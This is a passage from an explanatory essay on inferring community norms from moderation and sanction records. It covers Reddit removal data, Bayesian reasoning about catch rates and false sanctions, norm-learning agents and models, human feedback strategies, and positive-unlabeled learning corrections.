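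The estimate could also be too high, because some communities accept comments that break a macro norm, and a crowd worker reading a comment in isolation cannot know this. Political subreddits may allow inflammatory claims, and subreddits for sexual content allow pornographic links. Park and colleagues found that violations made up 14.46% of surviving comments in r/politics but only 0.90% in r/AskHistorians. However, when they excluded political and sexual subreddits, the overall rate for 2016–17 fell only from 6.25% to 5.26%.

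Two other findings bear on whether moderators tolerated the remaining comments or just missed them. Subreddits with more moderators per comment tended to have fewer surviving violations, as we would expect if moderators elsewhere lacked time. But in 2016–17 the average surviving violation had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 7.32, compared with 10.27 for comments in general. That is a milder reaction than a norm against personal attacks would suggest, though voters may upvote a comment for being funny while still thinking it breaks the rules.

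The removal rates are therefore best read as estimates of how consistently moderators enforced eight broadly shared norms, rather than how well each community enforced its own. They are still alarming as estimates of label error. Even if half of the surviving "violations" in 2020 were acceptable where they appeared, moderators would have removed only about 19% of the real violations.

### A norm or a moderator's habit?

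Kim and colleagues tried to infer moderators' criteria directly from their removals. Their Partial Attention Transformer randomly splits each training comment into two pieces, scores each piece, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because the model has learned to score fragments, it can later score a phrase on its own. They trained one model per subreddit and compared 60 of them on a shared list of phrases.

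Some results seem to reflect real local norms. Place names such as "Utah" and "San Francisco" scored unusually high in r/Games, which suggests that its moderators are strict about off-topic comments. Other phrases are only correlated with violations. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, against an average of 0.56, because users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. The norm is presumably against such accusations, but a model that relies on the word would also penalise a comment about Russian elections. "Asian man" also scored 0.96 in r/Games, though the moderators probably didn't intend to ban mentions of Asian men.

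The word "mod" is the hardest case, with scores ranging from 0.18 to 0.99 across subreddits. Some classifiers flagged every neutral mention of moderators in the chatbot-written test comments. Kim and colleagues looked for confirmation in real comments. In 34% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 80% of the comments containing "mod", and in 16% they had removed more than 90%. The researchers took this as evidence that many communities tolerate little discussion of moderators.

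But they counted these comments in their balanced data, which greatly exaggerates removal rates. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, a 90% removal rate in balanced data corresponds to a true rate of 32%. If they remove 1%, it corresponds to 8%. So even in subreddits where the balanced figure is 90%, moderators may have left up most comments about moderators. Those true rates are still several times the average, so something about these comments clearly attracts removal, but it isn't a ban on the subject.

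Moderators also have a personal stake in these decisions. In 2016–17 they removed about 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, and about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar ones. Abuse of volunteers is a good reason to remove a comment, but the macro norm also covers criticism, including complaints about removals and calls for more transparency. When a moderator deletes a complaint about their own decision, the deletion is weak evidence of what the community wants. If members would object to such removals, the classifiers have learned the moderators' habit, and the intended norm is more permissive.

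On average, ChatGPT predicted removals no better when given a subreddit's written rules than when given only its name. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognises common violations such as hate speech, and that moderators' more specific criteria often can't be inferred from the rules.

The gains were much larger than average in some subreddits. The rules raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games, but classifiers trained on each subreddit's removals still did much better, at 0.82 and 0.85. These scores come from 100 test comments per subreddit, so they are imprecise.

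Kim and colleagues also used a different question in each version of the test. The question was whether moderators would delete the comment when the prompt gave the subreddit's name, and whether the rules prohibited the comment when the prompt gave the rules. Both sets of answers were graded against actual removals, so a model that applied the rules perfectly would be marked wrong whenever moderators departed from them. The rules may also have been newer than the removals, since the team collected them through Reddit's data service and moderators can change their rules at any time. The result shows that supplying the rules this way did not help to predict removals, but it is weak evidence that the rules are a poor guide to what moderators intend.

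### When moderators disagree with each other

Most data sets record only the outcome of a moderation decision, so a removal looks undisputed even if moderators disagreed about it. Alipour and colleagues used logs from subreddits that had chosen to publish their moderators' actions. These logs include approvals as well as removals, so they show when one moderator reversed another. Of the logged actions, 13.54% belonged to disputed cases, in which at least two moderators had made opposite decisions.

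Most of these disputes seem to have started with a bot. According to the paper, 87% of disputed cases began with a bot's action and ended with a human's, and in 93% of those a human approved a comment immediately after a bot had removed it. One filter for racist terms removed a comment in which a user jokingly called themselves a "europoor". The exact share is uncertain because the paper also reports that 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases involving only humans. If both figures are right, the human-only cases must average at least 27 actions each, which seems unlikely.

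A model trained on the bot's initial removals would learn the bot's mistakes. Using the last decision, as Alipour and colleagues do, seems better. When one human reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, and they interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. But 51 days is a small difference when some of these moderators joined more than ten years before others, and the reversals may reflect authority as much as better judgment.

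Undisputed removals can be wrong. In some political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments containing words such as "idiot", including one from a user who was "scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed these removals. They may have agreed with them or never reviewed them.

Disputes are more common for some norms than for others. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases with a stated reason and only 5% of the undisputed ones. Rules about format, such as a minimum length, caused little disagreement. This makes sense, because a moderator can count characters but has to guess whether someone is trolling.

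Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to predict the final decision from the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules. They used equal numbers of approvals and removals, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, and about 0.51 on both disputes between humans and undisputed decisions involving a bot. Much stronger models now exist and might do better where the comment is hard to interpret, but they could not recover a reason that was never in the text.

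These subreddits are not typical of Reddit. Many are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, and all volunteered for public scrutiny. Moderators elsewhere may disagree less, or their disagreements may not be visible.

### Removals that have nothing to do with the text

Moderators often act on a thread or an author instead of a particular comment. In Alipour and colleagues' logs, for example, they put whole threads under review. The 2018 collection partly addresses this problem by excluding replies to removed comments, but that filter would not remove a comment written directly under a post if moderators later cleared the entire thread. A friendly comment could therefore enter the data as a violation.

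Restrictions on authors are also common. *Who, Why, and How* analyses 11.8 million messages from 2021 to 2025 in which moderators or bots explained a removal to the user. The most common specific reason is low karma, followed by an unverified account and a new account. Together these make up about half of the explanations, while harmful or illegal content makes up about 1%.

The proportion depends heavily on who sent the message. Account problems make up 55% of explanations from bots, 18% of those from shared moderator-team accounts and 15% of those from moderators' personal accounts. Bots can attach a message to every removal, whereas people often remove a post without explaining why, so half is probably too high an estimate for removals in general. But it gives some idea of how many removals a text classifier might have no way to predict.

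Low-karma users probably write differently from everyone else, so removing their posts does more than add noise. For example, newcomers to a gardening forum are more likely to ask how often to water a cactus. Suppose newcomers write 80% of such questions, and a bot removes every post by a newcomer. Moderators will then appear to remove at least 80% of these questions, even if they welcome them. A classifier trained on the removals will learn that asking how often to water a cactus breaks a rule.

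Adding the author's karma and account age to the description of x would fix this, because the classifier could then learn that the same questions stay up when established users ask them. Nobody can do this with the public version of the 2018 collection, since the team left out authors' identities to protect their privacy. Dropping removals made for account reasons is simpler, if the log gives reasons. In Alipour and colleagues' logs, only about 594,000 of 3.7 million comments had a usable reason.

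### Errors in choosing the surviving posts

Even a perfect set of removals can produce a misleading model if the surviving posts are not sampled the same way. Spangher and colleagues found such an error in their own data in 2026. They had taken removals from nine subreddits in the 2018 collection and gathered surviving posts from the same subreddits for comparison. The removals covered 11 months, but the surviving posts from each subreddit covered only one to six days.

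Their model could therefore separate the two groups partly by date. A post that mentioned an event from the wrong month was almost certainly a removal, whether or not it broke a rule. The team discovered this when they inspected the features a simple model used and found names from particular news stories.

They replaced the surviving posts with a sample spread evenly over the 11 months, and removed bot messages and moderation notices from both groups. They then retrained a simple model whose only input is short strings of letters. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen removed post a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one; random guessing gives 0.5. The simple model's AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.760 for five subreddits that mostly feature humour, and from 0.834 to 0.808 for four that feature longer writing. Their full model's AUC fell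 by 0.02 to 0.03.

The error was modest, but ordinary testing would not have revealed it. The test posts had the same date mismatch as the training posts, so the flawed model appeared to be the more accurate one.

Kim and colleagues' data have a milder version of the same problem. Their removed comments run from May 2016 to March 2017, but their surviving comments come only from October and November 2016. If users of a subreddit quarrelled with their moderators in February 2017, the data would include the complaints that were removed but not any that survived. That could be another reason "mod" scored so high. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by spreading their surviving comments evenly over the whole period.

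### Checks before training

Several of these problems are cheap to find before anyone trains a model, and difficult to notice afterwards.

1. Plot the dates of the removed and surviving posts for each subreddit. If they differ, draw new surviving posts from the same weeks as the removals.

2. Train a crude model first, using only short strings of letters or features such as length and date. A very high score is a warning. In another of Spangher and colleagues' data sets, a model picked out the finalists in a cartoon caption contest with an AUC of 0.996, because the magazine had printed their captions with curly quotation marks. After a first round of cleaning, the figure fell to 0.730.

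3. Keep all the comments from one thread together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, if moderators cleared a thread about a football match, a model could do well on the test by recognising the match.

4. Separate the removals by who made them and why, as far as the log allows. Account restrictions and thread removals should not count as judgments of the text. Bot removals that no human reviewed deserve a separate category, because they show what a filter matches and not necessarily what its authors wanted.

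5. Record the share of comments that moderators removed in each subreddit before balancing the data. Without it, nobody can convert the model's scores back into real removal rates.

6. Ask people who know the community to read some of the surviving comments. If 4% are violations, a random sample of 400 will contain about 16, which is enough to put the true rate between roughly 2% and 6%. If there are many, it is safer to treat surviving comments as unlabeled than as acceptable.

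7. Set aside comments that a bot removed and a human restored. Someone has actually looked at these and decided that they were acceptable, which is rarely true of a surviving comment. A model that still wants to remove most of them has learned the filter.

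## Interpreting an act that went unpunished

A comment that is still online may be permitted, or it may be a violation that no moderator saw or that a moderator saw and let pass. Anyone who infers a forum's norms from surviving comments needs some idea of how often each of these happens.

Suppose users post 1,000 comments, half of which break a norm. Moderators see 20% of the violations and remove half of those, so they remove 10% of all violations. They also remove 1% of the permitted comments. That leaves 945 comments online: 495 permitted ones, 400 violations that moderators never saw, and 50 that they saw and left up. A surviving comment therefore has a 52% chance of being permitted, barely above the 50% for all comments posted. If moderators removed 90% of violations instead, 91% of the surviving comments would be permitted.

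Of the violations still online, only those that moderators saw and let pass are any evidence of tolerance.

### Ten acts, one punishment

Say a newcomer wants to know whether a forum prohibits users from linking to their own blogs. The newcomer starts with even odds that it does, then sees ten users post such links. Moderators remove one of the links.

If the norm exists, all ten links are violations, and moderators remove each with probability c, the catch rate. If it does not, all ten are permitted, and moderators remove each with probability f, the false sanction rate. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each observation multiplies the odds by how likely it is if the norm exists, divided by how likely it is otherwise. With c = 10% and f = 1%, the calculation goes like this:

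1. Even odds are 1.
2. A removal has a probability of 0.10 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the removed link multiplies the odds by 10.
3. A link stays up with probability 0.90 if the norm exists and 0.99 if it doesn't, so each surviving link multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909.
4. Nine surviving links multiply the odds by 0.909⁹, or about 0.424.
5. The final odds are 1 × 10 × 0.424 = 4.24, which is a probability of 4.24/5.24, or 81%.

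For k sanctions in n acts, the general formula is:

final odds = prior odds × (c/f)ᵏ × ((1 − c)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the newcomer instead assumes a catch rate of 90%. The removed link multiplies the odds of a ban by 90, but each surviving link divides them by about 10, so after nine surviving links the odds are about one in ten million. The newcomer has seen the same ten links and applied the same rule, but is now almost certain that the forum permits links. This is correct given the assumption, because moderators who remove nine violations in ten would hardly ever leave nine out of ten online.

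The false sanction rate matters too. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the same record and a 10% catch rate would give a probability of only 55%. If it were zero, a single removal would prove that the norm exists, however many links survived.

This calculation takes the ten links as given, but their number is also evidence. If the forum prohibited such links and users knew it, we would expect fewer of them. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines both kinds of evidence. In the paper, software agents watch others travel through a network of locations, where a norm might forbid one location or require a particular next stop. For each candidate norm, an observer calculates the odds that it exists, compared with there being no norms at all. One part of the update uses the routes that others chose, and the other uses the sanctions they received.

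The sanction part has three rates: the probability that someone observes a violation, the probability that an observed violation leads to a sanction, and a small probability of punishment for some unrelated reason, such as malice. The catch rate is the product of the first two, ignoring the occasional unrelated punishment of a violator. In the experiments, agents could comply with the norms after relatively few observations, and the method did better than earlier ones, which had assumed that agents nearly always comply or nearly always violate. But Cranefield and colleagues fixed the three rates in advance, so an observer with the wrong rates could make the newcomer's mistake.

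### Ten acts and one absent enforcer

Multiplying the ten factors is correct only if the outcomes are independent once we know whether the norm exists. Cranefield and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply the probabilities for each step of a route. The assumption could easily be false on a small forum, because the same person may be responsible for every link.

Suppose all ten links appear on one evening. The forum has a single moderator, who is online one evening in ten and removes 90% of violations when online. A faulty filter also removes 1% of these links, whether or not the forum permits them and whether or not the moderator is there. The average catch rate is still about 10%, since 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. The probability of exactly one removal in ten depends on whether the moderator was there:

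| | Norm exists | No norm |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator away (90% of evenings) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Moderator online (10% of evenings) | about 1 in 100 million | 9.1% |
| Average | 8.2% | 9.1% |

The odds are now 8.2/9.1, or 0.9, a probability of 47%. The record and the average catch rate have not changed, but the newcomer has gone from believing in the norm to slightly doubting it. If the norm exists and the moderator was online, almost all the links should have been removed. The single removal was therefore probably the filter's mistake.

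Dependence also limits what the newcomer can learn when moderators remove nothing. If the outcomes were independent, ten surviving links would reduce the probability of the norm from 50% to 28%, and a hundred would reduce it to less than 0.01%. If the links were all posted on the same evening, the probability would be 47% after ten survived and still 47% after a thousand, because the moderators' absence that evening would explain why they all survived.

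Ten links spread over ten evenings would be much better evidence. If the moderator's presence on one evening did not depend on their presence on the others, the probability would be 81% again. Knowing whether the moderator was there on the single evening would help even more. If the log showed the moderator removing other comments throughout the evening, the newcomer could be almost sure that no norm existed. If the moderator was away, the ten links would not change the odds.

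Similarly, one sheriff's office was responsible for all the years in which West Virginia's pawnshop law went unenforced in Fayette County, so each year should not count as a separate decision to tolerate unreported purchases.

### Learners that assume someone was watching

One way to simplify the problem is to consider only acts that an enforcer could see, as Tan and Ong (2019) did in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, a study of how people infer norms. They treat a norm as a constraint that everyone in a situation shares, while each person also has their own desires.

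Their 200 American participants read two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching unnoticed, either asks Bailey to return the tray or says nothing. The other story is about littering. Some participants estimated how likely Casey was to speak up, depending on whether there was a norm and whether Casey wanted the tray returned. The researchers put these estimates into Bayesian models, which predicted how likely a norm would seem after each possible action. They compared these predictions with other participants' judgments.

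Casey cannot have missed the tray, so if Casey says nothing, either there is no norm or Casey doesn't mind. Participants thought a norm was more likely when Casey objected and less likely when Casey said nothing.

The models needed desires as well as norms to match people's judgments closely. A model with norms but no desires had a correlation of only 0.38 with those judgments in the tray story and 0.46 in the littering story. Three models with both had average correlations between 0.91 and 0.94. They differed in whether norms affect what people want, what they do, or both. Tan and Ong favour the model in which norms affect both, but it was the worst of the three in the tray story and the best in the littering story, so the correlations alone don't show which model is right. Many participants were also sure that the norms existed before anyone in the story acted, which makes this a weak test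 of how people learn an unfamiliar norm.

Vinitsky and colleagues also count only acts that someone was in a position to punish. In one of their simulations, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of them there are, so the group does best by planting only one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Each agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted, or turns grey when it has been eating without planting.

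An agent has an opportunity to punish when its beam is ready and another agent is within range. If it doesn't punish, that counts as approval. Every agent trains a classifier on the whole group's punishment decisions. It then gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for punishing otherwise.

The groups with classifiers earned more than groups without them, and on average more than half of their berries were a single colour. Some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. In a second game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but not as well as those that learned from everyone's.

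Requiring an opportunity to punish largely rules out acts that nobody could have seen, but not acts that an enforcer ignored because it had other priorities. An agent can't fire and move in the same step, so it may ignore an offender to reach a berry, and the classifier will count this as approval. Agents also fire at each other to compete for food, which the classifier counts as disapproval. Neither is an error where punishment defines the norm, but on a real forum the first would be a missed violation and the second a false sanction.

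The 50% cut-off is less of a problem here than it appears, because Vinitsky and colleagues sample 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished events in training and give the two groups equal total weight. This moves the cut-off to the average rate of punishment, as balancing the data would.

A record may also lack punishments for an act because enforcement succeeded. Once agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it, and the classifier gets no new examples. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the second game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why, but suggest that the classifiers may have stopped identifying a behaviour as wrong because it no longer occurred.

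*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the simplest case for interpreting an unpunished act. The benchmark puts a language model into a simulated café, shop or other public place with an arbitrary hidden norm, such as a required way of queueing. Every violation gets an immediate public sanction and no permitted act does, so c is 100% and f is zero. A single unpunished act therefore refutes any rule that would prohibit it.

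Models still had difficulty with this. The best one, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44%, and in 91% when it was told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. In one trial it inferred that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a member of another group. It held to this rule while others made 173 such moves unpunished, and dropped it only after being penalized itself.

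A low expected catch rate would not justify this. If the model expected 10% of violations to be punished, 173 independent unpunished moves should still reduce even odds that the rule exists to less than one in ten million. The model would have had to expect almost no enforcement. At 1%, with no false sanctions, the probability of the rule would still be about 15%. Li and colleagues found that models generally learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from permitted behaviour.

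### Learning from what people do

A learner can also ignore punishment and ask which norms would explain how people behave. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that begin with 68 candidate rules and a low probability for each. An agent assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. It raises a rule's probability when others act as someone following the rule probably would, and lowers it when they don't.

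The agents live by a river and an orchard, where apples grow only if the agents keep the river clean. In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, including an obligation on "cleaners" to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn by trial and error from sanctions typically need millions.

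This experiment has no sanctions, so every act goes unpunished, and the newcomer draws no conclusion from that. It becomes less confident that an act is prohibited when it sees people do it, so widespread violation can mislead it even though an absent enforcer can't. In Washington before 1950, it would have seen restaurants refuse Black customers year after year and concluded that no norm forbade this.

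The newcomer was also unsure of an obligation that did exist. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner to deliver them. Because the farmer often failed, the newcomer's average confidence in this obligation was only 40% after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a better learner would distinguish a norm that people fail to meet from one that does not exist.

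The opposite error, accepting a false rule, was more common. When all five norms were active, the newcomer accepted 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. In some runs it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The cleaner never let the river get that dirty, so nobody had broken this rule. Other false rules overlapped with real ones, because the newcomer assessed each rule separately, so it did not reduce its belief in one when another already explained the behaviour.

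Sanctions could help a learner tell norms from habits, but only if the learner pays attention to them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a language model join a group of other models discussing exam questions. The group shared its reasoning with the newcomer only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". In one experiment, the group required a particular symbol but also had unenforced habits, such as using the word "velmish". One newcomer inferred that every message must include the symbol and all the habits. This copying continued even when the researchers penalised it.

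### When silence is the feedback

In the same experiments, the group sanctioned a newcomer by replying "No response." A newcomer who took this to mean that nobody objected would wrongly conclude that the act was allowed. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often show disapproval by ignoring or avoiding someone, so a learner has to be able to recognize a sanction before it can count unpunished acts.

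Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, studied this ambiguity with human trainers. Volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats that approached from 12 points around a field. After each move they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers divided the trainers' strategies into four types, according to whether correct and incorrect moves usually got a response. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, counted 227 training sessions:

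| Strategy | Correct move | Incorrect move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

Many of these volunteers had trained dogs, which often involves treats and little punishment. Balanced feedback was much more common among paid workers recruited online. But very few people in either group used the punishment-focused strategy, which most resembles a log of removals, fines or arrests. Intuitions from teaching about what silence means could therefore be a poor guide to an enforcement record.

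The learning algorithm, called SABL, uses three numbers to describe a trainer: the probability of saying nothing about a move that seems correct, the probability of saying nothing about one that seems incorrect, and the probability of misjudging a move. Suppose a reward-focused trainer stays silent after 10% of moves that seem correct and 90% of those that seem incorrect, and misjudges one move in ten. The probability of silence is then:

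- after a correct move: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%
- after an incorrect move: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

If the move was equally likely to be correct or incorrect beforehand, silence from a reward-focused trainer lowers the probability that it was correct to 18%. Silence from a punishment-focused trainer with the opposite habits raises it to 82%. A balanced trainer is equally likely to stay silent after a correct or an incorrect move, so the probability stays at 50%. Assuming that a trainer is balanced is therefore a safe choice, but it ignores any information in the silence.

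A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the trainer's strategy during training. It starts with an estimate of the correct moves and calculates how well each possible combination of the two silence rates explains the feedback so far. It weights the combinations by how well they fit to determine how much silence should count for or against a move. It then updates its estimate of the correct moves and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing. If the trainer mostly rewards the moves that now seem correct and ignores the others, silence will count against a move.

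I-SABL first needs some situations in which explicit rewards or punishments have shown which move is right. This explains why, in a study comparing it with the version of SABL that assumes a balanced trainer, the two took about equally long to learn half or three quarters of the correct moves, but I-SABL was much faster at learning all of them. It learned them all in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

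The algorithm assumes that a trainer keeps the same strategy throughout. In the first volunteer study, trainers did so in 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. Loftin and colleagues suggest that some trainers began to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly getting things right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes another strategy, in which trainers praise a good action less and less as the learner adopts it. Silence after a good action would then become more common, even though the trainer's opinion of the action had not changed.

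### Estimating the catch rate along with the norm

The newcomer to the forum could treat the catch rate as unknown, as I-SABL does, which is better than confidently assuming the wrong rate. If the newcomer considers catch rates of 10% and 90% equally likely, seeing one of ten links removed raises the probability of the norm from 50% to 68%, because the record makes a 90% rate very implausible if the norm exists. But if the newcomer considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the probability stays almost exactly at 50%. The ten links are evidence about the norm only when combined with some knowledge of how moderators behave.

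That knowledge could come from acts whose status is already clear. Suppose the newcomer has also seen 100 links that obviously broke the rules, and moderators removed ten of them. If moderators would catch prohibited blog links at the same rate, the probability that blog links are prohibited rises to about 80%, nearly as high as if the newcomer had known the catch rate exactly. The newcomer can estimate the false sanction rate in the same way from clearly permitted acts.

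Explicit permission would provide examples of permitted behaviour. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that people can tell either that it must not throw something away or that it may. The robot learns general rules from these statements and assumes that anything not forbidden is allowed. When nobody comments on an action, the robot may repeat it but does not count it as an example of permitted behaviour. Few enforcement records contain explicit permission, although a moderator's decision to restore a removed comment comes close.

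The learners would need different changes to estimate a catch rate:

| Learner | Source of the catch rate now | What it would take to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Cranefield and colleagues | Fixed in advance | Replace the fixed rates with a range, and add sanction data for known violations |
| Tan and Ong | Participants' estimates | Add the possibility that nobody saw the act, and data on how often bystanders object to known violations |
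| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | None, as there are no sanctions | Add sanctions to the model and the observations |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | None, as punishment defines the norm | Define violations separately from punishment, and label some independently |
| Loftin and colleagues | Inferred from feedback | Already possible where explicit feedback shows which moves are correct |

The model by Cranefield and colleagues would need the least change, but a learner that saw only sanctions could not tell its first two rates apart. An enforcer who sees 20% of violations and punishes half of those leaves the same record as one who sees 10% and punishes them all, though only the first knowingly lets violations pass. The learner would also need a log of what the enforcer looked at, such as the reports a moderator opened.

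If moderators enforced every norm at the same rate, a learner could in principle tell prohibited acts from permitted ones without known violations. Prohibited kinds of act would have a sanction rate near 10% and permitted kinds near 1%, and the two groups would be easy to see with enough examples of each kind. Selective enforcement makes the groups harder to separate, because a kind of act that is removed 4% of the time could be a prohibited one that moderators rarely notice or a permitted one that a filter often removes by mistake. It also makes known violations less useful. If moderators remove 10% of obvious advertisements because a filter looks for shop names, a learner can infer little from that rate about how often they would catch a link to somebody's blog.

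## Correcting for missing and biased sanctions

Suppose that moderators removed 300 of the 10,000 comments in which users linked to their own blogs. The forum allows such a link when it answers somebody's question and prohibits it when it is only promotion, but the data don't show which links were which. If moderators never remove a permitted link, the removal rate of 3% is the product of two unknowns:

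s(x) = v(x)c(x)

If 10% of links are promotional and moderators catch 30% of those, the record will show sanctions on 3% of all links. It will show the same 3% if 30% are promotional and moderators catch 10% of them. The violation rate v and the catch rate c are therefore not identifiable from the record, which means that no amount of data of this kind can separate them.

Medical researchers have the same problem, because many people with a disease are undiagnosed. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes two ways in which a model of diagnoses can go wrong without fitting the data any worse. It can multiply every v by some number and divide every c by the same number, or it can swap the two functions. On a forum, a swapped model would present the moderators' working habits as the norm and vice versa.

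Every correction therefore needs an assumption from outside the record. It is easier to see what each assumption does on a forum where we know the truth:

| Kind of comment | Posted | Violations | Catch rate | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog link, by day | 5,000 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Blog link, by night | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Advertisement, by day | 500 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Advertisement, by night | 500 | 500 | 10% | 50 |

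An analyst sees how many comments users posted and how many comments moderators removed, but not the two columns in between. The analyst also knows that this forum never allows advertisements.

### Assuming a constant catch rate

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning. The sanctioned acts are known violations ("positives"), and everything else is unlabeled instead of permitted. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, solved the simplest version, in which every violation has the same chance c of ending up among the labeled examples. The violation probability is then

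v(x) = s(x)/c

To use this, an analyst trains an ordinary classifier to predict which comments moderators removed, estimates c, and divides the classifier's output by c. For blog links, dividing an output of 3% by the forum-wide average c of 30% gives the right answer, 10%. The output has to be an accurate probability, so scores from a classifier trained on balanced data must first be converted back into real removal rates.

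Dividing by c also corrects the 50% cut-off that made every act on a lightly moderated forum look permitted. An act is more likely than not a violation when s(x) is above c/2, which is 15% here, so advertisements, at 30%, count as prohibited.

Elkan and Noto also give a formula for the probability that an unsanctioned act is a violation:

w(x) = ((1 − c)/c) × (s(x)/(1 − s(x)))

For a surviving blog link, this is (0.7/0.3) × (0.03/0.97), or about 7.2%. That agrees with the table, where 700 of the 9,700 surviving links are violations. An analyst can enter each surviving link into the training data twice, as a violation with weight 0.072 and as a permitted comment with weight 0.928, and train a new classifier on the result.

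The correction depends on c, which Elkan and Noto recommend estimating as the classifier's average output over the labeled examples. In their test on 500 simulated positives and 1,000 negatives, with a fifth of the positives labeled, 20 labeled examples gave an estimate of 0.193, close to the true 0.2. But their proof relies on every labeled example being of a kind that is certainly positive. On the forum, half of the removed comments are blog links, which are usually permitted. The average output over removed comments is therefore (300 × 3% + 300 × 30%)/600 = 16.5%. Dividing the advertisements' 30% by 16.5% would imply that 182% of advertisements are violations.

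An impossible figure like this is at least easy to notice. Using the highest output, 30%, instead of the average corrects it. Elkan and Noto offer this option but warn that the highest output varies more by chance, because it can depend on a single example. This matters less when the highest output comes from a group of 1,000 advertisements.

Advertisements are what Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call an anchor set, a recognisable part of the data in which every case is positive. Their survey lists four assumptions that make it possible to estimate c. The strongest is that violations and permitted acts never look alike. Assuming that an anchor set exists is weaker, and the weakest assumption is only that the distribution of permitted acts is not a mixture that includes the distribution of violations. Someone who knows the forum can check an anchor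 set by reading a sample of it, but the assumptions weaker than this one are harder to check because they concern the distribution of violations that nobody has labeled.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about testing whether the catch rate is constant. Its experiments use artificial data in which the researchers hide labels either at a constant rate or at a rate that depends on x. No test can settle the question from removal rates alone, because an analyst can always set c equal to the highest removal rate and attribute all differences between the rates to v. A test also needs information about v, which anchor sets provide. On this forum, moderators removed 50% of advertisements posted by day and 10% of those posted by night, so the catch rate is not constant. Park and colleagues' estimates for Reddit differ even more between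 kinds of violation.

An analyst who ignored this would divide both removal rates for blog links by 30% and conclude that 16.7% of daytime links and 3.3% of night-time links are violations. The total would still be correct, at 1,000 violations, but the model would estimate that a blog link posted at noon is five times as likely to break the rules as one posted at midnight.

A weaker assumption is enough to rank acts. Bekker and Davis describe the case in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled. On a forum, this means that moderators catch blatant violations more often than doubtful ones. If the catch rate always rises with v(x), the sanction rate ranks every kind of act correctly. This assumption is plausible for tired human moderators but much less so for keyword filters, which can catch a doubtful comment that contains a listed word and miss a blatant insult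 that is misspelled.

### Letting the catch rate vary

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, allow each positive case its own chance of receiving a label. They call this chance the propensity score, and for an enforcement record it is the catch rate c(x). A sanctioned act with a catch rate of c(x) stands for 1/c(x) violations, of which all but one went unsanctioned. On the forum, each removal by day represents two violations and each removal by night represents ten:

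250/0.5 + 50/0.1 = 500 + 500 = 1,000

This gives the right total and the right split. To train a classifier, the method counts each night-time removal as ten violations and minus nine permitted comments. The minus nine cancels the nine missed violations that appear in the data as permitted. Of the 5,000 blog links posted by night, 50 were removed and 4,950 survived, so the method gives the correct number of permitted links, 4,950 − (50 × 9) = 4,500.

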